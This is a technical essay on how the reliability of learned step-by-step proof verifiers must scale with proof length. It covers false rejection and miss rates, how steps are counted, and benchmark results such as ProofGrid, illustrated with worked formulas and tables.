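# How verifier reliability must scale with the number of steps in a multi-step proof

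## Proof steps, step verifiers and their two kinds of error

Language models write mathematical solutions with many steps, and readers need a way to check these solutions before relying on them. One way is to translate a solution into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every inference mechanically. Another is to leave the solution in ordinary mathematical prose and have a second model read it. This second model is a *learned verifier*, which means it learned to judge solutions from training examples. It can be used on any mathematics that people can write down, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

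Many learned verifiers check a solution step by step, passing or flagging each step. An error rate that looks harmless on one step may matter a great deal over a long proof, because the verifier can make an error at every step. Under idealised assumptions, we can calculate fairly cleanly how low the rate must be for a verdict on a proof of *n* steps to be trustworthy. The answer is messier in practice, and in both cases it depends on what counts as a step and what counts as an error.

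### A solution with one wrong step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 model-written solutions and had experts mark the earliest error in each, if there was one. One problem asks for the whole number *x* between 0 and 180 for which cos *x*° = cos 568°. Condensed, and with its conclusion on a line of its own, a model's solution runs:

1. The cosine repeats every 360°.
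2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. The cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore *x* = 28.

The third line is wrong because it omits the minus sign in cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), and so *x* = 152.

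A *step* is one unit of a written solution that the verifier judges separately, and *n* is the number of steps. A step is *correct* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into its formal definition. The verifier receives the problem and the solution up to some step, and should answer YES if that step is a valid inference from what precedes it and NO otherwise. Steps 1 and 2 are correct by this definition but step 3 is not, so step 3 is the *first wrong step*.

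Steps 4 and 5 are harder to label. Step 4 is true regardless of the earlier steps, while step 5 follows from them but is false. One could call both correct, because neither contains a new mistake, or both wrong, because they continue a broken argument. The definition doesn't settle this because its assumption no longer holds, and most researchers leave the correctness of such steps undefined. Balcan and colleagues allow the verifier any output after a fault. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gathered 800,000 human labels on steps and used labels only up to the first mistake, partly to limit the cost of labelling. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removed the later steps from the training data to avoid confusing training signals.

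*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, as in strict competition marking. Its annotators examined 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems by leading models of 2025 and marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. That 42% includes both new mistakes and inherited ones, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model goes wrong when every earlier step is right.

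Labeling proof steps also requires deciding how to treat a step that follows logically from a false fact. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give the example of a solution that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is false, but they count the conclusion as a correct logical step because it follows from the stated figures, and they assign the error to the line with the false figure. In a proof, a misquoted theorem is the equivalent of that false figure.

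### Judging steps, answers and prospects

A *process verifier* judges each step of a solution. When it outputs scores, researchers call it a *process reward model*, or PRM. An *outcome verifier* gives one judgement on the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome verifier in the usual way, on labels made by comparing final answers with an answer key, so a solution with the right answer was labelled correct even if its reasoning was wrong.

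The difference between getting the right answer and reasoning soundly is large on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human experts read solutions to 146 competition problems by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The answer was right in 80.1% of the solutions, and the reasoning was sound in 39.7%. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest of their four problem sets. Proof tasks may have no final answer to compare.

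A PRM's scores translate into a guess about where a solution first goes wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the rule down. If $r_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to step *t* being correct, then the probability that step *j* is the first wrong one is

$$(1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t ,$$

and the probability that there is no wrong step is the product of all the $r_t$. Scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20 on the first three cosine steps would put the first error at step 3 with probability 0.77. The scores on steps 4 and 5 do not enter, which suits steps whose correctness is undefined.

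The name PRM covers two quantities. In the formula above, a score is the probability that the step is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far, which is called a *value function*. The two can differ on the cosine problem. A strong model that continues from step 3 might find that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° positive, go back, and answer 152, so step 3 would have a high value even though it is wrong. A weak model might usually fail from step 2 onwards, which would give that correct step a low value.

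The confusion arises from how steps are labelled. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often sample several continuations from a step and label the step by whether they reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight, and in one version labelled a step correct if any of the eight succeeded. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with labels of this kind was much worse at locating first errors than one trained on 264,000 solutions with human labels, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench. Labels based on whether continuations succeed therefore seem to be a poor substitute for labels of whether the step is correct, at least for locating first errors.

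### False rejections and misses

A verifier can go wrong about a step in two ways, and the model that writes the solution, the *generator*, has an error rate too:

- The *false rejection rate*, *f*, is the probability that the verifier flags a step that is correct.
- The *miss rate*, *m*, is the probability that the verifier accepts a step that is wrong.
- The *generator step error rate*, *e*, is the probability that the generator's next step is wrong when all earlier steps are correct.

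In the cosine solution, *f* applies at steps 1 and 2 and *m* at step 3. Neither rate covers steps 4 and 5, but the verifier's output there still affects the verdict. A verifier that misses the error at step 3 but flags step 5 still rejects the solution. A verifier that wrongly flags step 2 also rejects the solution, so its verdict is correct even though its judgment of that step is wrong.

A single accuracy figure does not show the two error rates separately. If 95% of the steps in a test are correct, a verifier that passes every step is 95% accurate even though it misses every error (*f* = 0 and *m* = 1). Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

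Theorists speak of *soundness* and *completeness*. A verifier is sound if it never accepts wrong reasoning and complete if it never rejects correct reasoning, so misses are failures of soundness and false rejections failures of completeness. Balcan and colleagues argue that soundness usually matters more when a verifier guides a generator. After a false rejection the system can ask for another attempt, whereas after a miss it builds on the error. (Zheng and colleagues also use the phrase "completeness errors", for something else: a solution that leaves out a necessary condition or justification.)

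Papers use the phrase "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), it means rejecting a valid proof. Guo and colleagues use it the same way, since their "positive" class is the incorrect solutions. So does *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), where a false positive makes a search program turn back from a path that was still open. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it means accepting a proof in which an expert had found an error. Lightman and colleagues use the phrase for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. A reader who takes a "false positive rate" from one paper and puts it into a formula from another may therefore swap *f* and *m*.

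False rejections often come from differences in convention. *AdvancedMathBench* describes a verifier that rejected a valid stability argument because the proof used a standard approximation without deriving it again. Another verifier required open intervals in a construction where closed ones work equally well. In a set of 21 research-level proofs, Sun's verifier rejected all ten invalid ones but also failed to verify three of the valid ones. One of those three relied on a property that specialists in the field take for granted but the verifier did not assume. This suggests that *f* depends on the proof's author and intended readers as well as on the verifier.

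### How many steps a proof has

All three rates are per step, so they mean little without a definition of where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting line 3 of the cosine solution in two, after the identity, raises *n* from five to six without changing the mathematics. If all five lines are joined into a single step, *n* falls to one and the process verifier acts as an outcome verifier.

The number of steps in a formal proof can vary by a factor of thousands, depending on what counts as a step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that one line of Lean might correspond to thousands of steps in Metamath, a system with a minimal set of rules. The Lean line may call a *tactic*, a command that runs a whole decision procedure. They say that whether this is one step or thousands depends on the level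 of abstraction one wants. The count also varies within Lean. For one competition problem, *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes a single tactic that achieves what took over 2,000 lines in another model's proof.

Computer scientists had a similar problem with measuring running time and largely solved it. Programs in any reasonable language can be translated into the elementary moves of a Turing machine with at most a polynomial increase in their number, so the Turing machine can serve as a common standard. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see no widely accepted counterpart for deduction. Researchers in proof complexity choose a bare formal system and count steps in it, but a solution that a mathematician thinks of as two steps may then need thousands.

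Researchers divide prose solutions into steps by rules of thumb, and many split the text at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had blank lines after every fragment while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph, so they had a language model redo the breaks. Guo and colleagues join any step shorter than 12 tokens (words or parts of words) to its neighbour. Sun's verifier may split a step that is too coarse, so *n* can grow during the check.

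A figure such as *f* = 1% therefore depends on both the verifier and how the proof is divided into steps. Suppose we split every step into ten. If the chance of a false alarm is proportional to the amount of reasoning in a step, *f* should fall to about 0.1%, and little changes for the proof as a whole. If the chance is the same for every step, however small, the finer division produces about ten times as many false alarms. Neither extreme seems likely, and *m* may behave differently from *f*, since errors are easier to spot in a small step.

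### Proofs that fail without a wrong line

Suppose someone tries to prove that *k*² + *k* is even for every whole number *k*. They set *k* = 2*j*, find that *k*² + *k* = 2(2*j*² + *j*), note that this is even, and stop. Every line is correct, so the verifier has nothing to flag, but the proof doesn't cover odd *k*. If the proof had ended with "so the claim holds for all *k*", the verifier could have flagged that sentence because it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The same problem occurs when a solution proves a slightly different statement from the one in the problem.

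Balcan and colleagues concede that their formalism does not certify progress towards the stated problem, and that this matters more for proofs than for tasks such as checking that no action in a plan is unsafe. A natural repair is to treat every proof as if it ended with an unwritten step, "this establishes the claim as stated", and have the verifier judge that step too. The step would count towards *n* like any other, but checking it means comparing the whole proof with the problem, so there is no particular reason to expect the same miss rate as on a line of algebra.

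### The weakest link and four premises

Jacovi and colleagues took their title from the proverb about chains, and the idea has become the usual formalism: a chain of reasoning is correct if every step in it is. Guo and colleagues write it as a product. Let $V_i$ be 1 if step *i* follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 if it does not. Then the correctness of the solution is

$$V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n ,$$

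which a single zero brings to zero. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, get the same result by labelling beginnings of solutions instead of single steps. Once a beginning contains an error, so does every longer one, and the label on the full text settles the matter. The standard is severe. In the set of Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right and produced 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

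The claim is that a verifier must become more reliable as proofs get longer, because otherwise its chance of passing a correct proof decays exponentially. This claim relies on this formalism and three assumptions about the verifier. Later sections test all four premises.

1. **A proof is correct only if every step is.** The premise runs one way, since the missing odd numbers show that correct steps do not guarantee a proof. Even so it has exceptions. Jacovi and colleagues do not let an irrelevant step invalidate a chain, and a solution may contain a mistake that its author later notices and repairs, a case that Jia and colleagues treat separately.
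2. **The verifier accepts a proof only if it accepts every step.** Balcan and colleagues define acceptance this way, and Sun's verifier follows the same rule, though it re-examines a flagged step before it rejects anything. A PRM needs a further rule that turns its scores into a verdict.
3. **The verifier's error rate per step is fixed.** It has the same *f* and the same *m* at step 3 as at step 300, on routine algebra as on an appeal to a specialist convention.
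4. **The verifier's errors are independent.** A mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Jia and colleagues give a reason for doubt: each beginning of a solution contains all the shorter ones, so the inputs to successive judgements overlap almost entirely. A verifier that misreads a definition in the first line has the same line in front of it at every later step.

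## Why a correct proof is more likely to be rejected the longer it is

Suppose a verifier reads a correct proof of *n* steps. Every step is correct, so the only possible error is a false rejection. The verifier passes the first step with probability 1 − *f*. If *f* is the same at every step and the errors are independent, it passes the first two with probability (1 − *f*)², the first three with probability (1 − *f*)³, and so on. It accepts the proof only if it passes every step, so

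$$P(\text{the verifier accepts a correct proof}) = (1-f)^n .$$

If a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps (*f* = 1%), the probability that it accepts a correct proof halves every 69 steps. It rejects 63% of correct proofs with 100 steps.

The table gives the chance of acceptance for three values of *f*. The bottom row instead gives the *f* at which that chance is 95%.

| False rejection rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
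|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |
| *f* needed for 95% acceptance | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The figure of 90% appears three times, at 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, with *f* ten times smaller each time. It repeats because, for small *f*, the formula is very close to $e^{-nf}$, which depends only on *nf*, the average number of false alarms in a proof of *n* steps.

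### The δ/n rule

Suppose we can tolerate losing a correct proof with probability δ. Then (1 − *f*)ⁿ must be at least 1 − δ, and solving for *f* gives

$$f \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\delta}{n},$$

where the approximation is good as long as δ is small. For δ = 5% and 1,000 steps, the exact limit is 0.0051% and the rule gives 0.005%.

A false-alarm rate of δ/*n* per step is low enough whether or not the false alarms are independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm in *n* steps is at most *nf*, which equals δ when *f* = δ/*n*. The rate can also vary between steps, as long as it averages δ/*n* over the proof.

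Whether the rate has to be that low depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent. If they all fell on the same few proofs, a correct proof of any length would have a 1 − *f* chance of being accepted. For a given *f*, the chance of acceptance therefore lies between 1 − *nf* and 1 − *f*. For 30 steps at *f* = 1%, that is between 70% and 99%, and the 74% in the table is near the bottom of that range.

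Rates this low are hard to measure. A verifier with *f* = 0.005% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 60,000 correct steps (the same formula, with *n* = 60,000), so ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about that many correct steps with no false alarms. Hard2Verify, an olympiad-level set from Pandit and colleagues, has only 1,080 correct steps. Even if a verifier accepted all of them, its *f* could still be nearly 0.3%, and at that rate it would achieve 95% acceptance only on correct proofs of up to about 18 steps.

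### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude, was a library of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified both the theorem's statement and its proof as correct, in a joint announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

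A learned verifier that judged each of those lines separately would need an *f* of about 3 in a billion to accept the proof with 95% probability. With an *f* of 0.005%, which is low enough for a 1,000-step proof, it would raise about 850 false alarms on this one.

The limit on *f* depends on what counts as a step. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled 175,187 modules of the library, and that the independent checker nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and theorems that make it up. If each declaration is a step, *f* can rise to about 3.5 in 100 million. If each module is a step, it can rise to about 3 in 10 million. To confirm even this looser limit, a verifier would have to accept about ten million correct steps without rejecting any, and a whole module is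 much harder to judge than a line.

A deterministic checker avoids the problem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's kernel, a small section of code that applies fixed logical rules, and contrasts it with AI models, which are statistical. The kernel gives the same result for the same line every time, so it doesn't have a small chance of error on each line that would add up over 17 million lines. If it wrongly rejected some valid form of inference, the person or model writing the proof would see the rejection at once and prove the step another way, so every line has passed by the time the library is finished.

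The remaining risk is a bug in the checker, which doesn't compound with proof length in the same way. The defence is to write several versions of the checker in different programming languages, since two versions are unlikely to share a mistake. According to Mint, the communities ran Lean's official kernel, two other checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and third-party tools. Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, but this doesn't guarantee that they will accept a correct one.

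People still had to judge whether the theorem at the end of the library is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, and TecnoAndroid reports that experts compared the two statements. Every proof has this unwritten last step, "this establishes the claim as stated". A reader's error rate can be acceptable for one such step but too high for 17 million.

### Language models on proofs of three lengths

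Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested learned verifiers on short, medium and long proofs in a benchmark called ProofGrid. The proofs are in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and use a formal notation small enough to explain in the prompt. A program can therefore determine which proofs are correct, but the verifiers are ordinary language models that read the notation as text. Each model judges a whole proof at once rather than line by line, and names the first wrong line if it finds an error. Any *f* calculated from the results is therefore an effective rate, the rate at which a step-by-step verifier would have to wrongly flag correct lines to reject as many correct proofs.

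The first set has 300 short proofs, with a median length of 29 lines, and half of them are flawed. A theorem prover wrote 38, and a random error was then added to some of these. Four language models wrote the rest, and the errors in those proofs are the models' own. Three of the four were also tested as verifiers, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou found no convincing evidence that models judge their own proofs more leniently. Of the 24 models tested, the best seven judged 94–97% of the proofs correctly. When they also had to identify the first error and its type, they scored 89–94%.

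The weaker models erred in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, including at least 141 of the 150 correct ones. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of all the proofs.

**Medium-length proofs.** The second set has 300 proofs with a median of 71.5 steps, 53 of them flawed. Each step states a formula and cites the earlier formulas it is supposed to follow from, but names no rule, so the model has to work out whether it does follow. All the proofs come from theorem provers, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou made them harder to read by adding irrelevant citations and writing out some formulas in full instead of using names for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 98% of the proofs correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 95% and GPT-5.2 88%. False rejections outnumbered misses for models at every level of ability, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs.

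The third set has 50 long proofs, of 720 to 987 steps each (median 823). In 41 of them every step is correct, and the other nine each contain a single injected error. The proofs use the same notation as the short set but are far more intricate, with an average of 215.5 sections that begin by assuming something, nested to an average depth of 5.3. Only the four strongest models of the time took this test. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 69% of the proofs correctly, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. All four scored below the 82% they would have got by answering "correct" every time.

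Only nine proofs contained errors, so most of the mistakes must have been false rejections, at least for the two lower-scoring models. Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged 24 proofs, so it rejected between 15 of the 41 correct proofs (if it missed all nine errors) and 24 (if it missed none). By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected between 16% and 38% of the correct proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou take the scores as evidence that the models get very little information from these proofs, since even a weak signal should have shown that most were correct. But a model can judge individual lines very well and still get such a score. At 823 steps, a verifier that catches every error but wrongly flags one correct line in 1,000 accepts 44% of the correct proofs and rejects all the flawed ones. Its accuracy on this set is 54%, barely better than guessing at random.

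### Why length seems harmless on short proofs

Within the short set, accuracy hardly depended on length. Arkoudas and Batzoglou grouped the proofs by length, with about 30 or more in each group, and found that accuracy fell only gently up to 50 lines for the ten best models and somewhat more steeply for the other 14. In the medium-length set, length also made little difference to the best 12 models, after they excluded the 15 longest proofs as too few to plot. They concluded that size isn't the main difficulty in checking such proofs. This fits with how the work of checking grows only in proportion to length, while the search needed to write a proof can grow much faster.

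Exponential decay also looks flat over short proofs when *f* is small. At *f* = 0.1%, the chance of accepting a correct proof falls from 99% at 10 lines to 95% at 50. A group of 30 proofs has about 15 correct ones, so the expected number of correct proofs accepted differs by less than one between the shortest and longest groups, which is too small a difference to see in a plot. At 823 steps, the same *f* reduces the chance of acceptance to 44%.

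Compounding is easy to see in a harder task from the same benchmark, in which a model has to fill in blanks scattered through a correct proof and gets credit only if the completed proof works. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain the results with the same kind of product. If a model fills each blank correctly with probability *p*, it completes a proof with *M* blanks with probability about *p*ᴹ. Almost all of the 14 weaker models scored close to zero by the time proofs reached 30 to 35 lines, because their error rate per blank is high enough to bring *p*ᴹ near zero even in a short proof.

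### Extrapolating to the long proofs

The three sets allow a rough test of the assumption that *f* is fixed. One can calculate an effective *f* from the shorter proofs, use it in the formula with *n* = 823, and compare the prediction with the observed result.

If a model is equally accurate on correct and flawed short proofs, then Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 97% accuracy, accepts 97% of correct proofs at 29 lines, which makes *f* about 0.10%. At 823 steps it should accept 42% of correct proofs. It should reject about 99% of flawed ones, because a false alarm anywhere in a flawed proof also leads to rejection. With 41 correct proofs and nine flawed ones, its accuracy should be 0.82 × 42% + 0.18 × 99%, or about 52%.

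The assumption is unnecessary for the medium-length set. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report each model's accuracy on the flawed proofs and on the whole set. Subtracting one from the other shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 2% of the correct proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 about 4% and GPT-5.2 about 12%. Over 71.5 steps, these are effective rates of 0.03%, 0.06% and 0.18% per step. The corresponding rates for the short proofs are 0.10%, 0.21% and 0.18%.

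| Model | Long-proof accuracy, extrapolated from short proofs | Extrapolated from medium-length proofs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 80% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 36% | 66% |

Two of the six extrapolations, for different models and from different sets, are almost exactly right, but neither match deserves much weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the short proofs has a margin of error of two percentage points, and replacing 97% with 95% or 99% would change the extrapolated 52% to 37% or 80%. The change is this large because extrapolating from 29 lines to 823 means raising the accuracy to the 28th power, which magnifies any uncertainty in it. The observed figures also have margins of error of 12 or 13 points, because there were only 50 proofs.

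The gap between 32% and 69% for Claude Opus 4.5 is too wide for these margins to explain, but the assumption that mistakes split evenly between misses and false rejections might explain it. Among the best models, misses tended to outnumber false rejections on the short proofs, and the estimate of *f* falls with each mistake reclassified from a false rejection to a miss. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 18 mistakes on that set. If only one to three of them were false rejections, which is a very lopsided but possible split, a fixed *f* would fit its results on the long proofs.

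The sets also differ in many ways besides length. Deeper nesting should make a line of a long proof harder to check than a line of a short one, which would push the observed scores below the extrapolated ones. But language models wrote most of the short proofs, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe these as full of odd constructions at the edge of what the rules allow. A single theorem prover wrote all the long ones, so their lines may be more regular.

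A fixed *f* predicts the direction of the effect reasonably well but its size poorly. All three models did much worse on the long proofs than on either shorter set, but they did not all miss their extrapolations in the same direction. I would read the table differently if they had.

### What slows the decay and what speeds it up

Acceptance falls more slowly with length when *f* varies between proofs. Suppose *f* averages 1%, but is 0.1% on half of all proofs and 1.9% on the other half, perhaps because the second half comes from a field with unfamiliar conventions. At 100 steps, the formula with *f* = 1% gives 37% acceptance, but the true average is 53%. At 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.004% and the true average is 18%, nearly all of it from the easier half. Using the average *f* therefore underestimates acceptance for long proofs as a group and greatly overestimates it for the difficult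 ones.

Errors that share a cause have a similar effect. If a verifier misunderstands one rule and applies every other rule perfectly, it rejects any correct proof that uses that rule and accepts any correct proof that doesn't. After the rule's first use, further steps don't make rejection more likely. The chance of rejection therefore depends on how many *different* ideas a proof uses, which usually grows more slowly than the number of steps *n*.

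ProofGrid includes an example of a rule that a model misunderstands only some of the time. The rule allows one to conclude *X* from "*X* or not-*C*" together with *C*. According to the prompt, one of the two formulas *C* and not-*C* has to be the negation of the other, and it doesn't matter which. GPT-5.2 nonetheless rejected valid steps in several proofs because it judged the negation to be on the wrong side, and it accepted steps of the same form in at least four other proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found such inconsistency in all the models they examined and regard it as the most worrying pattern in their results. It makes false alarms a little more like independent random errors at each step, as the formula assumes, and a little less like the result of a fixed gap in knowledge.

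Some false alarms can be detected from the error report itself. In one case, GPT-4.1 reported an error in a correct proof, discussed it at length, and then concluded that the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions of errors averaged 281 characters when it was right and 424 when it had rejected a correct proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest using length as a simple warning sign. A system that discarded self-refuting reports, or queried the model again about suspicious ones, would have a lower *f* with the same model.

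The kind of step can matter more than the number of steps. In the medium-length set, one family of proofs follows implications up through the layers of a pyramid-shaped graph. These proofs are the second longest in the set but among the easiest. Magistral, a weaker model from Mistral, got 40% of them right, compared with 3% in a family about fitting pigeons into too few holes. Only the longest family, with proofs of up to 825 steps, was hard for the best models, but its proofs also contain by far the largest formulas, so length may not be the cause.

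Decay is *faster* than the formula if *f* rises as the proof goes on. There is an obvious reason why it might. A step near the end can cite anything before it, so the verifier has more to search through, and in a nested proof it has to keep track of which assumptions are still in force. Suppose *f* starts at 0.1% and climbs steadily to 0.5% at step 1,000. A fixed rate of 0.1% would give 37% acceptance, but the rising rate gives 5%. In general, if the rate at step *i* is *a* + *bi*, the chance of acceptance is roughly

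$$e^{-an - bn^2/2},$$

and the squared term eventually dominates however small *b* is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are at least compatible with something like this. It did much worse on the long, nested proofs than its record on flat proofs of medium length would suggest.

Showing the verifier one step at a time, with only the formulas that the step cites, should keep *f* from rising. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried something similar with nine leading models. They took one invalid step from each incorrect proof a model had written and asked the same model whether the step followed from the formulas it cited. They tested each model on between 58 and 161 such steps. Every model recognised all of its steps as invalid, gave counterexamples, and on average rated the errors as closer to trivial than to moderately hard. So the models could judge these steps in isolation, even though they had written them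 into a long argument. Because every step was invalid, the test measured missed errors rather than *f*, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the surrounding proof. This approach is harder to apply to ordinary mathematical prose, because a step rarely lists everything it depends on, and a verifier given too little context will flag correct steps as unjustified.

A verifier can also accept more correct proofs than the formula predicts by checking the later lines of a long proof less closely. It then raises fewer false alarms per line, but it also misses more errors. This is hard to detect with the long set, because only nine of its proofs are flawed. A verifier that accepted every proof without reading it would have scored 13 points higher than the best of the four models.

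## When a flawed proof gets through

Every correct step gives the verifier another chance to raise a false alarm, which is why it rejects so many long correct proofs. A flaw works differently, because the verifier gets only one chance to miss it, however long the proof is. If a proof of *n* steps contains *k* wrong ones and the verifier's errors are independent, it accepts the proof only by missing all *k* wrong steps and passing the other *n* − *k*:

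$$P(\text{the verifier accepts a flawed proof}) = m^k(1-f)^{n-k}.$$

If a proof has one flawed step, and the verifier misses a flaw with probability *m* = 10% and rejects a correct step with probability *f* = 0.1%, it accepts the proof 9.9% of the time at 10 steps, 9.1% at 100 and 3.7% at 1,000. Acceptance falls with length only because longer proofs have more correct steps that can trigger a false alarm. A second flaw lowers the acceptance rate far more than another 100 steps would, because the verifier then has to miss both flaws, which happens about 1% of the time.

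Steps that merely build on an earlier mistake count as correct in this formula.

### Rejecting a proof without finding its flaw

To name the first wrong step, at position *j*, the verifier has to pass the *j* − 1 correct steps before it and then flag it. The chance of that is

$$(1-f)^{j-1}(1-m).$$

With *f* = 0.1% and *m* = 1%, this is about 90% at *j* = 100 and 36% at *j* = 1,000. Yet if the only flaw in a 1,000-step proof is in its last line, the same verifier rejects the proof 99.6% of the time, though in most of those rejections it flags a correct line.

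Whole-proof verdicts show a similar gap. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs that experts checked from beginning to end. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 71% and 56%.

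False alarms may not explain all of this gap. The benchmark's designers observed that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before a fatal error, so they had the experts separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. A verifier that stops at the first wrong step may have found a slip in notation and never reached the fatal error.

A verifier can also flag a step after the one that contains the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a wrong step may look plausible in light of the earlier text and cause visible problems only later. Their method therefore checks both whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step can support the next. When a flaw becomes visible late, the verifier is less likely to name the right step, but it has more chances to reject the proof. If the consequences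 of a missed flaw lead the verifier to reject the proof half the time, an *m* of 10% at the flawed step becomes a 5% chance of accepting the proof.

### How length comes back through the generator

So far the number of flaws has been fixed. But a longer proof also gives the generator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Then a step is correct and passes with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*), and it is wrong and passes with probability *em*. Raising the first of these to the power *n* gives the share of all proofs that are both correct and accepted. Raising their sum to the power *n* gives the share that the verifier accepts at all. *Precision*, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, is the ratio of the two:

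$$\text{precision}=\left[\frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{(1-e)(1-f)+em}\right]^n .$$

For a generator with *e* = 1% and a verifier with *m* = 10% and *f* = 0.1%, the formula gives:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs among all those written | 37% | 0.004% |
| Correct proofs among those accepted | 90% | 36% |

At 1,000 steps the verifier makes a correct proof more than 8,000 times as common as it was, and most of the proofs it accepts are still wrong. (It also accepts only about one proof in 23,000, so sampling whole proofs of this length is very expensive.)

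The false rejection rate, *f*, hardly affects precision. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% leaves precision for 100-step proofs at 90%, because false alarms remove correct and flawed proofs in nearly equal proportion. False alarms reduce the number of accepted proofs, but the fraction of those that are correct depends mainly on *e* and *m*.

When *em* is small, precision is close to $e^{-nem}$ (where the first *e* is the mathematical constant, 2.718…). Keeping the share of wrong proofs among the accepted ones below δ therefore requires

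$$em \lesssim \frac{\delta}{n}.$$

With *e* = 1% and δ = 5%, *m* can be about 5% at 100 steps but only 0.5% at 1,000. The limit is δ/*n*, as in the rule for false rejections, but here it applies to the product of *e* and *m*, so a better generator allows a less reliable verifier. If *e* falls to 0.1%, an *m* of 5% is enough at 1,000 steps.

How low the verifier's miss rate must be depends on *ne*, the average number of mistakes in a proof. If generators improve so that a 1,000-step proof contains no more mistakes than a 100-step proof used to, the miss rate doesn't have to improve, but the false rejection rate still does.

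### One flaw or ten

The precision formula assumes that mistakes occur independently. If every wrong 100-step proof instead contained exactly one flaw, and 37% of proofs were still correct, precision would be about 85% rather than 90%. It would be lower because under independence some wrong proofs have two or three flaws, which makes them easier to catch.

This correction has a much larger effect on longer proofs. At 1,000 steps, it reduces precision from 36% to 0.04%. Under independence, a typical 1,000-step proof from this generator has ten flaws, and the verifier has a one in ten billion chance of missing all of them. The verifier reaches 36% precision by rejecting proofs with so many flaws that it is almost certain to catch at least one.

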